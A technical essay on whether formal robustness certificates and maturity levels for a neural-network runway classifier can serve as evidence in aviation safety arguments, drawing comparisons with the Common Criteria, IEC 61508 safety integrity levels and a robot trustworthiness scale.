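Paul and colleagues tried the approach on a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a small neural network that does the same job as TaxiNet. The FAA report gives the network's average errors, which are four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions, but it gives no verifier results. A developer may support a premise in the report's arguments with proofs, tests or both, because the report does not prescribe a method.

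Whether certificates count towards a requirement can depend on its wording. In their safety assessment, Paul and colleagues list "robustness failure" as a hazard, meaning that noise or a tilted image causes the network to give a wrong answer. To mitigate it, they require the training data to include all known variations, other than deliberate attacks, that can affect the output. This requirement covers the data but not the trained network's behaviour, so a team could satisfy it and still get an unstable network, and the runway classifier's 700 certificates would not count towards it. Paul and colleagues call the requirement notional and leave its quality outside the scope of their study. A requirement that the estimates stay within stated limits under stated disturbances would address the hazard more directly, and a verifier could check it.

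To catch wrong estimates in operation, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This check would not help if darkness led all three to the same wrong estimate.

### Different objectives under similar names

An applicant has to check what each rule means by robustness before submitting a certificate. In DO-178C, for example, robustness concerns abnormal inputs and conditions, and an image that differs from a good photograph by two brightness steps is hardly abnormal. Moy and Ledinot describe how Dassault-Aviation used formal analysis to show that even abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred assertions in the flight control software of its Falcon jets. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assertions, and theorem provers handled the rest.

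The table compares several definitions:

| Source | Term | Meaning | Relevance of the 700 certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, in Moy and Ledinot | Robustness | Correct operation despite abnormal inputs and conditions | Slight |
| Draft SAE standard, in Cofer | Robustness | Response to inputs near the edge of the operating domain | Only for photographs taken near that edge |
| Draft SAE standard, in Cofer | Stability | Response to disturbances around the training data | Close, although the certificates concern test images |
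| EASA's concept paper | Robustness | Same level of performance in all foreseeable conditions | Partial |
| Agogino and colleagues | Robustness | Intended behaviour under limited variation of the input | Direct, for the variations that the verifier covered |
| FAA, in Bezzecchi and colleagues | Sensitivity | Change in the output when an input changes | Direct, near the 700 images |

A proof that earns credit under one of these definitions may therefore earn none under another.

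Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply outside aviation. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and includes guidance on assurance arguments. The landing aid's developers could use ISO/IEC 24029-2 to plan their verification, but they would earn credit for following it only if an aviation authority accepted it as a means of compliance.

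### Who approves the perturbation set?

A certificate meets a stability or robustness objective only for a particular perturbation set. DO-333 and the NASA and FAA reports don't give a value of ε for a runway camera. In practice, the applicant proposes one and the authority accepts or rejects it, for instance in an FAA issue paper or an EASA certification review item. Paul and colleagues want a broader group, including customers, safety engineers, AI engineers and regulator representatives, to agree on the operating conditions.

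Applicants have always written their own software requirements, and in ordinary aircraft software an assessor can usually trace these back to something the aircraft has to do. Agogino and colleagues note that this is much harder for perception. A requirement that sets ε, such as "stable up to 2/255", does not follow from "the aircraft must not land on an occupied runway". Under DO-178C it is a derived requirement, one that developers add because of a design choice. Brown and colleagues state that formal methods cannot show that a derived requirement is correctly defined or has a reason to exist, so a person has to review it.

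The reviewer could first check the camera noise. Even at the lower noise level considered earlier, one frame in 175 exceeds the limit of 2/255, or about one every 17 seconds at ten frames a second. The assumption that noise always stays within the limit is then false, and the developers would have to raise ε or show that the system can tolerate such frames.

A reviewer who is unsure about ε can't just ask for a larger value, because a network certified with too large an ε will miss faint aircraft. For many other requirements, asking for a wider range does work. If a temperature sensor should never read above 100 degrees, a proof that covers readings up to 120 leaves a margin. For ε, the reviewer needs a lower limit from someone who knows the camera and an upper limit from someone who knows what the aid must detect.

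Suppose the aid must report an aircraft only five steps brighter than the runway, so ε must stay below 5/255. If the camera's noise at dusk requires ε to be at least 6/255, no value satisfies both limits. The authority should then refuse credit for any per-pixel certificate at dusk, and the developers would have to find a better camera, exclude dusk from the operating domain or write a different requirement for dusk.

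## Whether a maturity level can serve as evidence in a safety argument

The engineer's argument needs six premises, and several are hard to defend. Her company has already given the runway classifier level 4, so she might try a shortcut. Under the claim that small disturbances do not turn "occupied" into "clear", she could simply write: "The classifier has level 4, which requires formally verified robustness." That sentence is true, but it supports the claim only with five further premises:

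- **Version:** the assessor awarded the level to the network that is now in the aircraft.
- **Property:** the verifier proved the property that the claim is about.
- **Perturbation set:** the proofs cover the disturbances that the claim is about.
- **Operating domain:** the certified images represent the places and conditions in which the aid will fly.
- **Result:** a network with poor verification results would not have received the level.

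She would have to defend most of these premises even if she cited the 700 proofs directly, but the one about the result arises only because she cites the level instead.

### Retraining and a new airport

Suppose the developers retrain the classifier with 5,000 new photographs, and its accuracy on ordinary tests rises from 95% to 96%. The 700 proofs are about the old network, which is no longer in the aircraft. The company's register still lists the classifier at level 4, because the register identifies the product but not the weights file. The version premise is now false, even though the classifier is more accurate.

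The developers then verify the new network and get certificates for only 400 of the 1,000 images. The assessor finds a valid verifier's report and awards level 4 again. The version premise now holds, but the result premise fails because the certified share has fallen from 70% to 40% without changing the level.

A short calculation shows how little such a level is worth as evidence. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the network has certificates for more than 80% of occupied runways. A team with such a network gets level 4 with probability 0.95, and a team with a worse network gets it with probability 0.90. Once she learns that the classifier has level 4, her confidence should be

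0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

A maturity level supports a claim only if the level is less likely to be awarded when the claim is false. If the scale required both the 80% and an independent check, a worse network might get the level with probability 0.05, and her confidence would then rise to 95%.

Now suppose the developers keep the original network but the aid moves to a new airport. All 700 proofs remain valid. But the runway there is pale concrete, the approach faces the evening sun, and the verifier certifies only 80 of 200 photographs from the site, so the premise about the operating domain fails. The perturbation set may also be wrong if the camera amplifies its signal in dim light and the noise reaches three brightness steps. The property can change too. If two runways cross at the new airport, an aircraft on the other one may be an obstacle, so a stable "clear" that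 was correct before could now be wrong.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a similar problem with operating records. A failure-free history is statistical evidence for a new use only if the inputs there have the same distribution. In the paper's example, a certain combination of inputs switches a program into a maintenance mode, and it stops doing its critical job. That combination never occurred in the old records but occasionally occurs at the new customer's site. Certificates transfer somewhat better because each one remains true of its own image, but the certified share measured on the old inputs does not carry over to the new ones.

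### Pointer, threshold or premise

An engineer can use a maturity level to direct readers to the underlying proofs while citing the verifier's report as evidence. This is safe if the entry identifies the exact report, because deleting the level would not weaken the argument.

She might also use a level as a threshold, for example by barring classifiers below level 4 from flight trials. This safely keeps out networks that nobody has analysed, as long as she doesn't treat reaching level 4 as proof that a network is robust enough.

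Using a maturity level as a premise in its own right is risky, since the level replaces the report and nobody checks the evidence behind it. The best argument for allowing this is that assessors cannot re-examine every proof. The French research institute CEA-List, whose tools helped the electronics company Thales obtain a top-level security certification, reports that the formal models and proofs for such software can run to tens of thousands of lines. An aircraft manufacturer with dozens of suppliers has to rely on other people's checking, just as it relies on compilers it did not write. If a competent, independent body has examined the proofs and awards its levels by strict rules, its verdict is real evidence.

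This is a good reason to have an outside body check the proofs, but not to leave out what the proofs show. Checking 700 proofs may take days, while anyone can read "250 of 500 images of occupied runways, at ε = 2/255" in a few seconds. The outside body can judge whether the proofs are valid, but only the engineer knows whether they are the ones her claim needs.

Assessors can also recheck a random sample of the proofs with a different tool. If 5% or more of the 700 proofs were false, the chance that the tool would confirm all of a sample of 59 would be below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. This works only if the two tools do not share a fault. Two leading verifiers did share one, through a library they both relied on.

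### Formal methods in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (2022) are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. They define seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Higher levels give more confidence but cost more. EAL6 requires a formal model of selected security policies. EAL7 adds formal descriptions of the design, a formal demonstration that these descriptions correspond, and more testing. EAL7 is practical only for products with narrowly focused security functions.

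Under the Common Criteria, rigour does earn a higher level, but the level grades only the evaluation. A separate document, the security target, describes what the laboratory evaluated, including the product's boundary, the threats, the security functions and the assumptions about the product's surroundings. According to the general model in the Common Criteria, the requirements that make up a level "play no role" in covering the security problem. Evaluators can object to unrealistic assumptions, but they take the accepted ones as true without testing them. If a security target for the landing aid assumed a clean lens, a failure caused by dirt would not count against the level.

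Shapiro argues in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that even an EAL7 rating is of no use to a buyer without the security requirements it was assessed against. A customer who needs a program that paints the screen black might buy one rated highly for reliably painting it red. Microsoft obtained EAL4 for Windows 2000 against requirements meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community", which is a poor description of internet users.

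Shapiro also says that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software. This conflicts with the 2022 edition, which requires developers to provide the implementation, such as source code, from EAL4 upwards. But his main point still holds, and it applies directly to a claim of "robustness formally verified" with no stated ε.

In practice, certificates are most useful as references to the reports that accompany them. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI (2019) awarded EAL7 to ProvenCore version 1.0 with a one-page certificate that lists the product, the developer, the level and an accompanying report, but not the properties that the developer proved.

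ANSSI's *Cryptographic library NESLIB 6.11.3 on ST31R480 (B02)* (2026) tells buyers to read it with the security target. The report covers only the evaluated version and does not guarantee that the product has no exploitable vulnerabilities. The library received EAL5 with additional requirements, but the international recognition agreement accepts the certificate only at EAL2 with one addition. An argument that uses "EAL5" as a premise may therefore carry less weight in another country, even though the library and the evidence are the same.

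The Common Criteria also warn against adding up levels. Certifying two components separately gives no formal assurance about how they interact, so the standard has separate packages for combined products. High levels for the runway classifier and the radio monitor would likewise not show that the aid combines their outputs correctly.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, links levels to failure rates. Each safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The table combines the limits that Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, reproduce with Ladkin and Littlewood's figures for the failure-free operation needed to demonstrate them at 95% confidence:

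| Level | Maximum dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Maximum failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

For software, the standard recommends development methods for each level, including formal proof at the more demanding ones, instead of requiring anyone to demonstrate these rates. Developers may infer the failure rate from the methods they used.

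Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, calls this an abuse of the standard and sees "no technical basis" for the link. He gives the example of a program of 200,000 lines that a team developed with a process suitable for SIL 1. The team found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained at the start of operational testing. If N faults remain and the team tests for T hours, fixing each fault after its first failure, the failure rate is at most

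λ ≤ N / (eT)

where e ≈ 2.718. With T = 1,060 hours, this guarantees an average of only 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. The software then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, but even a generous estimate from its record gives only 14,000 hours. Bishop calculates that the same process could meet the SIL 1 target for a program of 10,000 lines, because a smaller program has fewer faults. The methods alone therefore cannot determine the failure rate.

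The larger system was nevertheless safe enough for its purpose, because other safeguards limited the effects of dangerous failures.

Habli and colleagues describe a "large inductive gap" between following a good process and achieving a low failure rate. They cite *Software Safety* (McDermid, 2001), in which McDermid called the assumption that higher levels produce more reliable software "questionable" but did not consider his evidence conclusive. To address the gap, they propose an explicit argument about the product that shows how each piece of evidence bears on the safety function.

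A defender can reply that the level was never meant to predict a failure rate for software. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that IEC 61508 deliberately attaches no probabilities to design faults. The standard instead gives a component a "systematic capability", which indicates how suitable the component is for a function with a given SIL. This answers the objection that the arithmetic is wrong, but it means an engineer can't infer a failure rate from the level.

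Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, looked for evidence in railway signalling, where SIL 4 implies at most 10⁻⁸ unsafe failures per hour. He estimated that SIL 4 equipment had run for about 710 million hours without causing an accident. Counting one accident to be cautious gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. But most unsafe failures do not cause accidents. Short assumed 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident, based on how often trains pass signals at danger without a collision. This gives 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which would be SIL 2 performance.

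He lacked data for much of the equipment in service. When he added plausible guesses for it, the estimate fell to about 10⁻⁸, the edge of the SIL 4 range. He acknowledges that the result is inconclusive. Decades of railway experience have not been enough to show whether equipment built to a given level achieves that level's failure rate, so we will not be able to show this soon for a new scale for neural networks.

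Robustness certificates, unlike prescribed methods, are evidence about the finished network, but a maturity scale loses that advantage if it records only whether a team ran a verifier.

### When the argument sets the level

An engineer can also start from the argument and work out which level the component needs. Safety integrity levels are set this way, and project teams at Sandia and NASA also choose their target levels.

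For a landing aid under attack, the fault tree already requires certificates for 90% of pictures of occupied runways if the radio monitor is present, or 99.9% if it is not. "Level 4" does not distinguish these requirements. Bishop makes a similar complaint about safety integrity levels. When two different subsystems protect against the same hazard, the software in both must still meet the level set for the whole function, so the designers get no credit for the second subsystem. The engineer should therefore specify the property, the ε and the certified share first. The company can attach a level afterwards if it helps managers.

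Using a maturity level as evidence risks circularity. If the safety plan requires level 4 and the classifier has level 4, the match shows only that the developers did what the plan required. The safety argument must also show that the plan required enough, which a maturity scale such as that of Oberkampf and colleagues by design does not assess.

### Graded trustworthiness for robots

A proposal from July 2026 joins levels and assurance arguments more closely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concerns AI systems that act through physical hardware, such as robots, and defines six levels:

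| Level | What the evidence has to support |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim of trustworthiness |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within physical limits and under constant supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills, with a person ready to take over |
| T3 | A complete task under specified conditions |
| T4 | Several tasks, with foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help |
| T5 | Continued trustworthiness as the system and its conditions change |

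A maturity level applies only to one combination of system, task, hardware, environment, authority and evidence, so one robot can have different levels for different jobs. Assessors consider capability, safety, system engineering, evidence and governance during use. The level cannot exceed the rating of the weakest safety-critical dimension, so even a large collection of proofs cannot make up for a missing fallback. A system can lose its level when its evidence expires, its configuration changes or it moves to a new operating domain.

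These rules would handle both of the landing aid's problems, because retraining would trigger a review of which evidence still holds and the level would not automatically carry over to the new airport. The proposal also calls for an assurance case whose main claim names the system's version, task and operating domain. But it leaves the numerical thresholds to later field-specific standards, so two assessors could still disagree about what counts as T3.

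The assurance case supports a claim, and the maturity level summarises how strong that claim is. An engineer who used the level as evidence in the same case would be supporting the argument with its own conclusion. An airport could reasonably cite the level in a larger argument about its runways, but it would have to check that the level covers its own site.

### The record behind a level

Existing schemes attach some of the necessary details to a level. Germany's information security office, BSI (2025), certified version 1.0.1 of an operating-system kernel at EAL4 with one addition, and the certificate is valid until 17 February 2030. In IEC 61508, a component's systematic capability holds only when users follow its safety manual, according to the definition quoted in Silmetric's *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014).

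For a level based on robustness certificates, the record needs at least the following entries. All the values for the runway classifier are invented:

| Entry | Runway classifier (invented values) |
|---|---|
| Version | Weights file 3.2, fingerprint 7e41c09a; contrast software 1.4 |
| Property | The correct label does not change |
| Perturbation set | Each pixel at the network's input changes by at most ε = 2/255 |
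| Choice of inputs | One random frame from each of 1,000 approaches at six airfields; 500 runways occupied, 500 clear; 900 frames by day, 100 at dusk |
| Proved | 700 (70%): 250 occupied, 450 clear; 684 by day, 16 at dusk |
| Refuted | 90 (9%) |
| Timed out | 160 (16%), after 1,000 seconds each |
| Wrong label before any change | 50 (5%) |
| Tool | Verifier A, version 2.1; verifier B confirmed 59 proofs chosen at random |
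| Arithmetic | Proofs assume exact arithmetic; the aircraft uses 32-bit numbers; 640 proofs have margins above the worst-case rounding error |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027, or any earlier change to the weights, preprocessing, chip, camera or list of airfields |

The engineer can see from this record that her original claim was too broad. The verifier proved the label for only half of the occupied runways. If all 60 proofs with small margins concern occupied runways, only 190 of the 500, or 38%, are safe from rounding errors. She can say little about evening landings from the 16 proofs at dusk, and she would need new photographs before she could claim anything about a seventh airfield.
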